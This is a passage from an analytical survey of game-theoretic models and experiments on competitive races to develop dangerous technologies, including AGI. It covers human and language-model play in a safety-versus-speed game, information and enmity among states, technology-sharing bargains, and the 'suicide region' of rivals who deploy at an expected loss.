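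Cimpeanu and colleagues also make some developers always act safely, starting with the best connected, or hubs. In a short race with a harmful level of risk, fixing the hubs' behaviour sharply reduces unsafe play among the other developers. In a long race, fixing only the largest hub is usually enough to make the whole population safe, even where unsafe play would have been beneficial. A regulator that targets hubs in a long race can therefore easily cause too much caution.

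### The race as an experiment

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned the model into a game for pairs of people. Each player took the role of a company and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round, after seeing both players' previous moves, progress and accumulated risk. Safe moved the company one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half steps. As in the long race above, each player earned 1 per round if both played Safe and 2 if both played Unsafe. If only one played Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6.

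The game lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the game lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and if the players were level, each got 50. Speed helped a player win but didn't bring the prize sooner.

At the end of the race, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, including the income from earlier rounds. The probability of a setback was a maximum risk $p$ multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe. Players who tied each faced this risk separately, and a player who lost faced no risk.

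Two players who are always safe expect $50 + 9 \times 1 = 59$ each. Two who are always unsafe expect $(1-p)(50 + 9 \times 2) = 68(1-p)$. A player who is always safe against an unsafe rival expects only 5.4, while the rival expects $121.6(1-p)$. Comparing these numbers gives three thresholds:

- Joint unsafe play pays more than joint safety when $p$ is below 13 percent.
- Joint safety is an equilibrium when $p$ is at least 51.5 percent.
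- Joint unsafe play is an equilibrium when $p$ is at most 92 percent.

At a maximum risk of 50 percent, unsafe play is therefore the only equilibrium between players who cannot change their action between rounds, and it leaves each with 34 instead of 59, a loss of 42 percent of the value. At 90 percent, safe and unsafe play are both equilibria, and unsafe play leaves each player with 6.8, a loss of 88 percent.

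But people can respond to each other, and Fernández Domingos and Han show that this changes the equilibria. They add two strategies that copy the rival's previous move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Always playing Safe is then never an equilibrium, because a player can beat it by playing Unsafe once to move half a step ahead, then copying the rival's safe play until the end. Even at a maximum risk of 90 percent, this strategy carries only a 10 percent risk in a nine-round race, and it raises the expected payoff from 59 to about 99.

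When the maximum risk is 10 or 60 percent, both players play Unsafe throughout in every equilibrium of this larger game. At 60 percent, they still lose 54 percent of the value. When the maximum risk is 90 percent, the only equilibrium is for both to start with Safe and copy each other, so both stay safe. Letting players respond to each other thus eliminates the 88 percent loss at that risk.

The equilibrium at 90 percent depends on the rule that only winners face a setback. A player who starts with Safe against an unsafe rival and then copies the rival stays half a step behind for the rest of the game. That player can't win but keeps 16.6 points from the rounds without any risk, whereas playing Unsafe from the start would yield 6.8. Losing would not protect the player from a disaster that struck everyone.

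### If either player's disaster ruined both

If a setback to either player wiped out both players' payoffs, two players who were always unsafe would expect $68(1-p)^2$ each, because they would have to escape two separate setbacks. The table compares the share of value they lose in each case.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | $L$ with private setbacks | $L$ if either setback ruins both |
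|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 0% | 7% |
| 50% | 59 | 34 | 42% | 71% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 54% | 82% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 88% | 99% |

Sharing the disaster doesn't change the players' incentives in the game with two strategies. A rival's setback would reduce a player's payoff by the same proportion whether that player was safe or unsafe, so the thresholds for both equilibria stay at 51.5 and 92 percent. The extra loss is entirely a hazard externality. Sharing the disaster also makes joint unsafe play harmful once the risk reaches about 7 percent, instead of 13.

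Han and colleagues report that their results for short races still hold when an unsafe developer's disaster also destroys some or all of a safe rival's payoff. The shared loss makes no difference in a short race because the safe rival has already lost the prize and has almost nothing left to lose. In a long race, it makes unsafe play more common because staying safe no longer protects a developer from its rival's disasters. But two unsafe developers still don't endanger each other in this version of the model, so it omits the extra losses in the table.

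### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 completed the experiment. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 choices after the first round. The maximum risk was 10 percent for 97 people, 60 percent for 105 and 90 percent for 136.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often at a 90 percent risk than at a 60 percent risk, and they expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict their play. The data supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both of these risks, and 64 percent of the time in a 10 percent treatment that the experimenters added later.

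If two players each chose Unsafe at random at the observed rate and tied, they would lose roughly 1 percent of the value at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 28 percent at 60 percent, and 47 percent at 90 percent. At a maximum risk of 60 percent, people probably did better than the equilibrium, which loses 54 percent. At 90 percent, they did much worse than players who start with Safe and copy each other, but much better than players who always choose Unsafe.

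The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was imitation. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. They also report that players who were behind took more risks, which gave the paper its title.

The evidence for that second finding is thin. In the simpler regression, being ahead goes with slightly more unsafe play, but the link isn't statistically significant. The expected effect appears only in a regression where the effect of a lead can depend on the players' previous moves. If both had just played Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this is significant only when the regression also includes the player's first move ($p$-value 0.048, against 0.113 without it). If the player had just played Unsafe, a larger lead instead raised those odds. The data are therefore most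 consistent with a narrower claim, that people who have been playing Safe become more willing to take risks when they are behind.

The evidence for imitation is stronger, but it too falls just short of significance ($p = 0.057$) in the regression that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline. They also warn that a player's choices depend on the whole history of the game, so none of these associations shows that one move caused the next. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't measure how much less risk people would have taken without one.

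### Language models in the same game

To compare people with AI systems, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the two-player game against copies of themselves (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. People averaged 56 percent.

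Averages do not show how varied the play was. Pham and colleagues sorted the games by their sequence of moves and positions and found eleven common patterns, all of which occurred among people. Both of Claude Opus 5's players stayed within two of the patterns in every game, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's play fell into three. A model whose average is close to the human one, as GPT-5.4-nano's is, can still play quite differently from people.

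Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe in nearly every round at the lowest risk and hardly ever at the highest. It played Unsafe in one third of rounds overall, which implies that it almost always played Safe at the middle risk too. Unsafe play has a higher payoff than joint safety only at the lowest risk, so the model's play was close to the coordinated benchmark, and two copies of it would have lost almost nothing. At the middle risk, they would have lost 54 percent under the equilibrium of the four-strategy game. But each copy would have faced a rival that behaved just as it did, which real developers can't count on.

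Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players for two of the models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it led or shared the lead and 33 percent when it was last. When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, GPT-5-nano instead chose Unsafe more often as a leader (63 percent) than in last place (50 percent). Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal occurs because a player who often chooses Unsafe is more likely to be in front. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85 percent of the time in any position. Adding players had no consistent effect on either model.

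The prompt affected the models' play more than their position in the race did. Across the models that Pham and colleagues tested with six descriptions of the executive, switching from the most cautious description to the most daring raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Human players' measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played. Pham and colleagues therefore treat the description as an instruction that the models follow, not as evidence that a model has a stable attitude to risk.

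Pham and colleagues are also unsure how well language models can follow the game. They tested this in detail on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which wasn't among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent of the time. In another test, they replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Whether the story around the game affected the model's choices then depended on which letter stood for Safe, although the game was the same. The model also failed the comprehension test for that version, so they don't interpret its choices there as strategy.

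Pham and colleagues call all their findings exploratory and limit them to the models, prompts and settings they tested. The races with more than two players were small pilots with no matching two-player condition, and adding a player also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt. The game leaves out communication, regulation, and harm to anyone other than the player who took the risk.

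## Races between states: what rivals know and how far behind they are

The players in the experiment above saw their rival's position after every round, but states racing for a new weapon usually can't tell how far along their rivals are. A wrong guess about who is ahead can drive the race. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. The political scientist Robert Trager co-wrote three related models, which cover what states know about each other, how far apart they are in the race, and whether a leader can get a laggard to hold back by offering it something in return.

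### Why luck makes a race safer

Emery-Xu and colleagues turn the teams of the 2013 game into two states and let luck help decide the winner. If $k$ is a state's score, its capability minus its safety, state $i$ wins with probability

$$P_i = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-m(k_i - k_j))},$$

where $m$ is the race's decisiveness. At an $m$ of zero the race is a coin toss, and as $m$ grows it approaches the 2013 rule.

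Suppose that both states know both capabilities, and that one of them adds a small amount $\varepsilon$ of safety. Its technology is then safer in the fraction $P$ of cases where it wins, which is worth $P\varepsilon$. But its chance of winning falls by $mP(1-P)\varepsilon$. Each victory it gives up costs it the difference between winning with its own safety $s$ and losing to a rival with safety $s'$, which is $s - (1-e)s'$ at an enmity of $e$. The state stops adding safety where the gain equals the cost:

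$$s - (1-e)s' = \frac{1}{m(1-P)}.$$

At the greatest enmity, $e = 1$, the left side of the condition is $s$, so doubling the decisiveness halves a state's safety if its odds of winning stay the same. The next table shows the risk of disaster, in percent, found by solving the condition for two rivals with $e = 1$. As in the 2013 game, this risk is also the share of value lost, $L$.

| Gap in capability | $m = 4$ | $m = 8$ | Higher score always wins |
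|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 56 | 50 |
| 1 | 15 | 19 | 0 |

Making a race more decisive, so that luck matters less, adds the most risk when rivals are evenly matched. When the gap is large, removing luck altogether makes the race safe, because the leader is certain to win even with full precautions. This is why Emery-Xu and colleagues say that decisive races are *usually* more dangerous. They prove that risk rises with decisiveness when states don't know their rival's capability. They prove only that a race with no luck is riskier than one that is nearly all luck when states know both capabilities.

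Their main illustration is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how far extra effort would get them, and scientists in several countries were still publishing key results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast the remaining time quite accurately. It then spent heavily to finish sooner, and went ahead with the first test although some of its physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. This sequence fits the model, but the war had also become more desperate by then, which would have raised enmity and produced the same behaviour.

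An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), applies the idea to AI. If developers could reach a transformative system simply by scaling up known methods, a lead in computing power would be highly decisive. If they still had to find the right algorithm among many candidates, luck would matter more and they would have less reason to cut corners.

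### What states do when they can see each other

Revealing capabilities can make nearly level rivals reckless, as in the 2013 model, but it can also reduce risk by showing states that they are far apart. The leader can then take precautions without losing its lead, and the laggard gains little by dropping its own. Without this information, weak states gamble whether or not they are close enough to catch up.

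In the 2013 model, openness between bitter rivals is at least as dangerous as secrecy. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that this holds only in decisive races. In their example, enmity is 0.9 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.44. By the draft's figures, at a decisiveness of 4 the states lose 36 percent of the value if each knows only its own capability and 31 percent if each knows both. At a decisiveness of 7, they lose 45 and 47 percent. Openness becomes the more harmful of the two at a decisiveness of about 6. Their explanation is that evenly matched rivals who know each other's capability quickly restore their precautions once luck starts to matter, while states that know only their own respond more slowly.

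This reversal is doubtful, because the formula for secret capabilities fails a simple check. If both states are certain to have the same capability, each can infer its rival's capability from its own, so secrecy and openness must be equally risky. But at a decisiveness of 5 and an enmity of 1, the condition above gives a risk of 60 percent, while the formula for secret capabilities gives 72 percent. The derivation treats luck as part of a rival's capability, as if the rival could see its luck before choosing how safe to be, whereas in the game Emery-Xu and colleagues describe, luck comes after that choice.

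Solving that game numerically, with an enmity of 1 and the same spread of capabilities, gives the following losses in percent.

| | States know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| $m = 4$ | 5 | 30 | 37 |
| Higher score always wins | 28 | 52 | 53 |

The published formula would give 40 instead of the 30, which makes openness look safer. With the correction, luck lowers the risk in every column but doesn't change the order. So the finding that luck makes races safer seems sound, but the advice that states in uncertain races should reveal their capabilities does not. Openness can still be safer when capability matters little and enmity is low, as in the 2013 model.

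There are historical examples of both effects. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviets had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a race that openness might have prevented. They contrast it with the Space Race, which began in earnest after the United States learned from the public launch of Sputnik that it was a close second. They also contrast it with South Africa's nuclear programme, which was secret and did not start a race with its rivals. These cases illustrate the mechanism but do not test it. The missile race also differs from the model because the United States held a false belief, whereas states in the model are uncertain but know the true odds.

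Rivals may also differ in how much they care about avoiding a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies care less than democracies do. In their model, a democracy takes fewer precautions when its rival is an autocracy that neglects safety than when its rival is another democracy.

### When a laggard gambles

Each state in that game chooses once, and a more capable state is no better at making a given design safe. The working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) changes both assumptions. Its states learn over time and must decide whether to deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better.

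Knowledge has three levels. In each period, a state below level three has a fixed chance of moving up one level. A state at level three has mastered the technology and can deploy it with no risk of failure or disaster. A state at level two can deploy a powerful version, which it barely understands, or a weaker version, which it understands better. A state at level one can deploy only the weaker version, which it barely understands. Deploying before level three can win the race, cause a disaster that hits both states, or fail, in which case the race goes on.

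The payoffs are equivalent to those of the 2013 game: 1 for winning, $1-e$ for losing to a rival, and 0 for a disaster. Delay does not reduce the payoffs, so coordinated states would wait for mastery and share $2-e$ for certain. The share of value lost is therefore the probability that the race ends in disaster. Stafford and colleagues report rankings and charts of this risk without calling it a loss, but their settings are enough to compute the share lost.

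In one chart, the risk of disaster is 11 percent for a version that a state barely understands and 1 percent for one that it understands better. The chance of moving up a level is 1 percent per period. Suppose also that the weaker version ends the race, in a win or a disaster, 14 percent of the time. A state at level two then has a 13 percent chance of winning and a 1 percent chance of disaster, while a laggard at level one has a 3 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of disaster.

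At an enmity of 0.5, the laggard doesn't take that bet. The leader deploys the weaker version until something happens, and the overall risk of disaster is 7 percent. If the laggard catches up first, both deploy the weaker version at the lower risk, and the overall risk is again about 7 percent. At an enmity of 0.9, the laggard takes the bet in every period, and the overall risk is 41 percent, compared with 7 percent if the laggard were level with the leader.

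The gamble is rational for the laggard, even though each attempt is almost four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win. If the laggard holds back, it will very probably lose, and losing is worth only 0.1 to it. Gambling raises its expected payoff from 0.12 to 0.16 and lowers the leader's from 0.91 to 0.49. The laggard gains about 0.05 while the leader loses 0.42, which is an extreme case of the hazard externality.

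This happens only when hostility and capability are both high. In the example, the laggard starts gambling at an enmity of about 0.79. If the weaker version ended the race only 12 percent of the time, leaving the laggard a 1 percent chance of winning, the laggard would not gamble until enmity reached about 0.94. With the original numbers, neither state deploys anything before mastering it when enmity is below about 0.14, and the loss is zero.

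Stafford and colleagues prove that this pattern holds more generally when the better-understood version is safe enough, the barely understood one is moderately risky, and learning is either slow or fast enough. The result depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that the weaker version ends the race in a given attempt. When this product is low, nobody deploys early. In a middle range, a level race is more dangerous than one with a laggard. When the product is high, the laggard gambles and the unequal race is more dangerous. They find the same pattern when a disaster harms only the state that caused it, and when there are more than two states.

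This seems to contradict Emery-Xu and colleagues, who find that evenly matched rivals are the most dangerous. The results differ because in their model, catching up only gives a state a better chance of winning. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, it also teaches the state how to deploy the same technology more safely and gives it a real chance of being first to master it. Which model fits depends on whether the trailing state lacks resources or understanding.

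As in the 2013 model, less of the danger would count as loss if the states valued having the technology sooner. That could matter a great deal here, because a leader at level two with a 1 percent chance of progress per period needs 100 periods on average to master the technology.

### How a safer technology can raise the risk

In the same model, a modest safety improvement can backfire. Stafford and colleagues start a race with one state ahead, vary the risk of deploying a barely understood version, and report the safest equilibrium at each level of risk. With an enmity of 0.3 and their chart's other settings, a risk of 22 percent per attempt is enough to deter both states from deploying while one is behind. If they draw level, they use only the version they understand better. Overall, the race ends in disaster about 4 percent of the time.

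If researchers cut the risk per attempt from 22 to 16 percent, both states find it worthwhile to deploy the most powerful version they can build, whether they are ahead or behind. The overall risk and the share of value lost then rise from 4 to 17 percent. The researchers would have to cut the risk per attempt to below 4 percent to bring the overall risk back to 4 percent.

Economists call this *risk compensation*, meaning that people take more chances when each one becomes safer. More hostile states begin to do this at higher levels of danger, because they are willing to deploy riskier versions. At an enmity of 0.6, the loss peaks at about 33 percent, when the risk per attempt is about 30 percent. Reducing the risk below that level lowers the loss, since both states are already deploying everything they have. Safety research is thus most likely to backfire between moderate rivals, who had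 been holding back because of the danger.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results on the most dangerous systems until the improvement is large, or work on making a weaker substitute safer. Reducing enmity, by contrast, never raises the risk in this model's safest equilibrium.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

If a frustrated laggard is the danger, the leader might offer it knowledge in return for staying out of the race. Stafford and Trager (2022) study such a bargain in *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. The laggard stops its own research, and the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both return to racing permanently.

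Research in this model produces ordinary advances that are immediately useful. Each advance has a small chance of turning out to be a transformative breakthrough, which ends the race. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states. The bargain reduces accidents because only the leader experiments, and the laggard receives designs the leader has already tried. It also saves the laggard from repeating the leader's work.

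Whether the bargain holds depends on how far behind the laggard is. If the laggard is too close, it prefers to race because it might win. If it is too far behind, the leader prefers to keep its discoveries because the laggard is no longer a threat. Sometimes the bargain holds only at a gap between these extremes, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. In their main example, the bargain holds when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind and fails when it is one or three behind.

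Stafford and Trager report only whether each state would cooperate, but their example gives enough information to calculate a loss. All values below are multiples of the cost of one period's research. A state that does research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery each period, and a discovery is worth 0.9 a period from then on. One discovery in ten is the breakthrough, which brings the winner 1 a period and costs the loser 4. The table gives the present value of everything that follows when the laggard starts two discoveries behind.

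| | Leader | Laggard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 24.9 | −4.7 | 20.3 |
| Technology-sharing bargain | 37.2 | −2.4 | 34.8 |
| Both research and share everything | | | 38.4 |

Racing loses 47 percent of the value achieved under the coordinated benchmark in the last row. The bargain loses about 9 percent, because the laggard's researchers sit idle. These figures exclude income from knowledge the states already have. If the leader starts with two discoveries and the laggard with none, including that income lowers the loss from racing to 24 percent.

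The bargain is also fragile. When the leader has just made a discovery and must decide whether to hand over an older one, keeping the deal is worth 43.9 to it and breaking the deal is worth 43.1. At a gap of three, breaking the deal would be worth 44.4. The laggard accepts the deal because racing would be worse, but it still expects to end up worse off than if all research had stopped.

Higher stakes can make such a deal easier. If losing the breakthrough lowers a state's payoff by only 1 a period instead of 4, no gap leads to a deal in this example, because the leader has too little to fear from a race. When ordinary advances are worth little, a large enough gap always prevents a race, either through a deal or because the laggard gives up without one.

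A leader could offer money instead of technology, but then the gap would grow. Once the laggard was far enough behind to give up anyway, the leader would have no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will rejoin the race before it happens, and a leader that expects the laggard to rejoin may never start paying. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to punish a broken promise. Stafford and Trager find some cases where only money works and others where only technology does.Ouick ordinary discoveries and a distant breakthrough favour technology.

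Technology-sharing deals don't always require perfect monitoring. In some versions of the model, the laggard could do research in secret, but the deal survives because the chance of winning isn't worth the cost of the research and the risk of an accident that would expose the secret work. In others, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, but the deal survives as long as the leader shares a discovery on a fixed schedule. That deal can still collapse if the leader has bad luck, makes too few discoveries and runs out of them to share.

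Stafford and Trager's real-world example is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The first US-Soviet drafts only restricted the spread of weapons. The promise to share technology came after other countries objected, including several that US intelligence had judged able to build a bomb within ten years. These countries were close enough to be a threat but could not be sure of getting a bomb, as the Goldilocks effect requires. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, and nine have them.

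It is unclear how much of this restraint resulted from the bargain. Many of these countries also had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. Stafford and Trager cite research finding that states which receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue weapons, though one of those studies also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. The leading states already had nuclear weapons in 1968, so the treaty was never tested in the stage of the race that the model describes, when no state has made the decisive breakthrough and each side may think it can get there first.

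## Why rivals race when winning is expected to do harm

Without a deal, the laggard in Stafford and Trager's example joins the race even though it expects to end up worse off than if all research had stopped. In some models all the rivals, including the leader, race to build a technology that they expect to do them more harm than good. The share of value lost, $L$, is then above 100 percent, provided that they could have gained something by coordinating.

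### The critical number of firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a disaster for everyone. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the industry towards speed and makes disaster more likely once AGI arrives. In Gan's calibrated cases, total risk also rises with the number of laboratories.

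Each firm expects to gain from AGI if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms still race for it. Dziuda explains in UChicago News that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

The paper's abstract describes this cutoff in words, without a formula. A much simpler model, which is not theirs but has the same ingredients, shows where such a cutoff can come from. Each of $N$ firms puts a share $x$ of its resources $R$ into speed, which gives it a hazard rate of success of $Rx$. The first AGI causes a disaster with probability $x$. A safe winner gets 1, the other firms get 0, and a disaster costs every firm $D$. At a discount rate of $r$, each firm expects

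$$U = \frac{Rx\,[(1-x) - NDx]}{r + NRx}.$$

A firm stops shifting resources into speed when

$$1 - 2(1+D)x = U.$$

The left side is what a little more speed brings, which is a better chance of winning now minus the added danger. The right side is what the firm gives up by ending the race sooner. At the cutoff, $U$ is zero, so $x$ must equal $1/(2+2D)$. Putting that into the first formula gives a critical number of

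$$N = 2 + \frac{1}{D}.$$

The critical number is four if each firm loses half the prize's value in a disaster, and twelve if it loses a tenth. The table uses $D = 0.5$. Firms with few resources have an $R$ equal to the discount rate, and firms with ample resources have an $R$ so large that discounting hardly matters.

| Firms | Disaster risk, few resources | Disaster risk, ample resources | Each firm's payoff, ample resources | $L$, ample resources |
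|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 25% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 4 | 33% | 33% | 0 | 100% |
| 8 | 36% | 37% | −0.11 | 184% |

In the eight-firm race with ample resources, a firm that quit would leave seven others racing and would expect to lose 0.18, which is more than it would expect to lose by staying in.

The table also reproduces a result that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues report for their own model. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of disaster when there are fewer firms than the critical number and raises it when there are more. In the simple model, this happens because extra resources bring the end of the race closer, which moves $U$ further from zero. Firms that expect to gain from the race then have more reason to be patient and take more care, while firms that expect to lose find waiting even worse and hurry.

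Limits on computing power can therefore backfire in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and progress. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, rules on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public project can each improve welfare, but only in some environments.

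Commitment works because rivals respond to it. Suppose one of the two firms with ample resources publicly fixes its share for speed at 15 percent instead of 25. The other firm's best response is to cut its own share to 21 percent. The risk of disaster then falls from 25 to 19 percent, the committed firm's payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.26, and its rival's rises to 0.37. Bueno de Mesquita adds that AI firms may call for regulation out of self-interest, since a common rule would relieve the pressure on each of them to cut safety.

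A public project that puts safety first could be a safer winner and could encourage private firms to be more careful, but it also adds a competitor. In the simple model, a public entrant with the same resources as each private firm that puts 10 percent of them into speed makes the private firms very slightly more careful when there are eight of them. When there are two, it makes them less careful, so the risk falls only from 25 to 24.5 percent.

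### When the most reckless player sets the risk

In an earlier model by one of the three economists, however, the race is most dangerous with two rivals and becomes safer with each additional one (Polborn, 2025, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*).

In this model, every player gets a version of the technology and chooses how tightly to restrict it. Looser restrictions make a player stronger in a Tullock contest for the prize. The chance of a disaster depends only on the loosest restrictions anyone chooses, so a player that is stricter than its rivals gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all players therefore choose the same level of restriction, and the player that most wants to win determines that level.

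Let $v$ be the value of the prize to that player, as a fraction of what a disaster would cost it, and let $\tau$ be the contest's decisiveness. If risk rises in proportion to looseness, the chance of disaster in the safest equilibrium is

$$\left[1 + \frac{N(N+v)}{(N-1)\,\tau v}\right]^{-1}$$

unless that exceeds the risk with no restrictions at all. Suppose that the prize is worth only a tenth of what a disaster costs and that $\tau$ is 3. The risk is 6.7 percent with two players, 6.1 percent with three and 2.6 percent with ten. With more players, a slight advantage is less likely to decide the contest, while a disaster is just as bad for each of them.

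Even with a disaster risk of only 6.7 percent, two players who value the prize equally each expect to lose 0.02 from the race. With no risk, each would expect to gain 0.05, so $L$ is 140 percent. If $\tau$ is 30, the risk rises to 42 percent and $L$ to 875 percent. Adding a third player at the original $\tau$ lowers the risk slightly but raises $L$ to 188 percent, because a disaster harms three players instead of two.

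These losses depend on the players choosing at the same time. If one of the two visibly quit first, the other would have nobody to beat and no reason to take any risk. The quitter would then get 0 instead of losing 0.02. With three players, quitting first would leave the quitter worse off. The remaining two would run a risk of 6.7 percent, so the quitter would expect to lose 0.067, compared with 0.029 if it had stayed.

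### How a shared disaster drops out of the decision

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes the strongest claim of this kind. He argues that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on when rivals deploy AGI. In his model, two players each decide when to deploy. The first to do so, the leader, pays a cost $I$. With probability $q$ the AGI is safe and worth $V$, of which the follower gets a share $S$. Otherwise each player loses $D$. Their payoffs are

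$$\text{leader: } (1-S)qV - (1-q)D - I$$

$$\text{follower: } SqV - (1-q)D.$$

The expected cost of disaster, $(1-q)D$, is the same in both lines, so it disappears when a player compares them. Leading is better than following whenever

$$V > \frac{I}{(1-2S)\,q}.$$

A player that asked only whether deployment would leave it with a profit would instead require

$$V > \frac{I + (1-q)D}{(1-S)\,q},$$

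which does rise with $D$. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the *suicide region*. There, each player would rather lead than follow, even though the leader expects a loss. If the winner takes everything, the region exists for any positive $D$. If the follower gets a share, it exists when $D$ is greater than $IS/((1-2S)(1-q))$. (Tan prints a different condition, which does not follow from his two thresholds.)

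Suppose the winner takes everything, AGI is worth $V$ to the winner if it is safe, deploying it costs 10, it is safe with probability 80 percent, and each player loses 500 in a disaster. Leading beats following when $V$ is above 12.5, but the leader expects a profit only when $V$ is above 137.5. Counting both players' losses, deployment is worthwhile only when $V$ is above 262.5. At a $V$ of 100, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower 100, so each would rather lead.

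In Tan's model, AGI becomes safer the longer players work on safety. If waiting had no downside, coordinated players would wait until AGI was almost certainly safe, and their combined expected payoff would be about 90. If they deploy now, it is minus 130, so $L$ is 244 percent. A strict race would end even sooner, because leading beats following as soon as the chance of safety passes 10 percent. At that point the combined expected payoff is minus 900, so $L$ is 1,100 percent.

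Tan stresses that the suicide region widens as $D$ grows, but only its upper boundary moves. A worse disaster turns more of the deployments the players would have made anyway into expected losses, but it doesn't make either player deploy sooner. The probability of disaster still matters to them, because an AGI that is less likely to be safe is also less likely to benefit them.

### What holding back has to achieve

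The cancellation compares deployment by this player with deployment by its rival at the same moment and with the same risk. It leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys yet, or that a rival under less pressure would take more care.

Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which holding back lowers the probability of disaster. If the winner takes everything, deploying is better than holding back only when

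$$qV - I > \Delta D.$$

The cancellation is the special case in which $\Delta$ is zero. In the example, the left side is 70 and the total risk is 20 percent. The table shows how much holding back must reduce that risk to be the better choice.

| Cost of disaster to each player | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|
| 100 | Impossible (70 points) |
| 350 | 20 points |
| 500 | 14 points |
| 1,000 | 7 points |
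| 5,000 | 1.4 points |

So a large enough disaster deters a player that has any influence over the risk, and the worse the disaster, the less influence is enough to deter it. This is why the two laboratories that each added 30 points of danger by hurrying stopped racing once a disaster left each of them 44 or more worse off. $L$ can exceed 100 percent only if holding back protects a player too little to make up for losing the contest.

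Tan himself brings $D$ back in one case, when a player believes it is safer than its rival. The player then expects holding back to increase the risk, so $\Delta$ is negative, and the worse the disaster would be, the more reason it has to hurry. With a $D$ of 500, a player that thinks its own AGI is 10 percentage points more likely to be safe has an extra 50 to gain from going first, and would deploy even if AGI had no commercial value. Tan calls this extra gain the *saviour premium*, and sees it in AI executives who say they must lead because others would be less careful. If two rivals both believe they are the safer one, at least one of them is wrong.

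Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, where he finds that a more destructive war does deter a first strike. A nuclear war would also harm both sides. The results differ because he assumes that waiting keeps the peace in the standoff, while a player that waits in the AGI race sees its rival deploy.

Whether waiting achieves anything depends partly on what each player expects the other to do. If a player in the example is sure that its rival will hold back, it loses 30 by deploying and nothing by holding back. If it is sure that its rival will deploy, it loses 100 by holding back. Deploying is the better choice only if the player thinks its rival is more than 30 percent likely to deploy. Mutual restraint and a rush to deploy are therefore both equilibria in the suicide region, whereas a prisoner's dilemma has only the rush as an equilibrium.

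In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find the same kind of problem among firms that must decide when to stop developing. Once the risk is high enough relative to the profit from going further, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too. If each firm immediately sees the other stop and both know that they are rational, the race ends by that point in every equilibrium. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster can also be an equilibrium.

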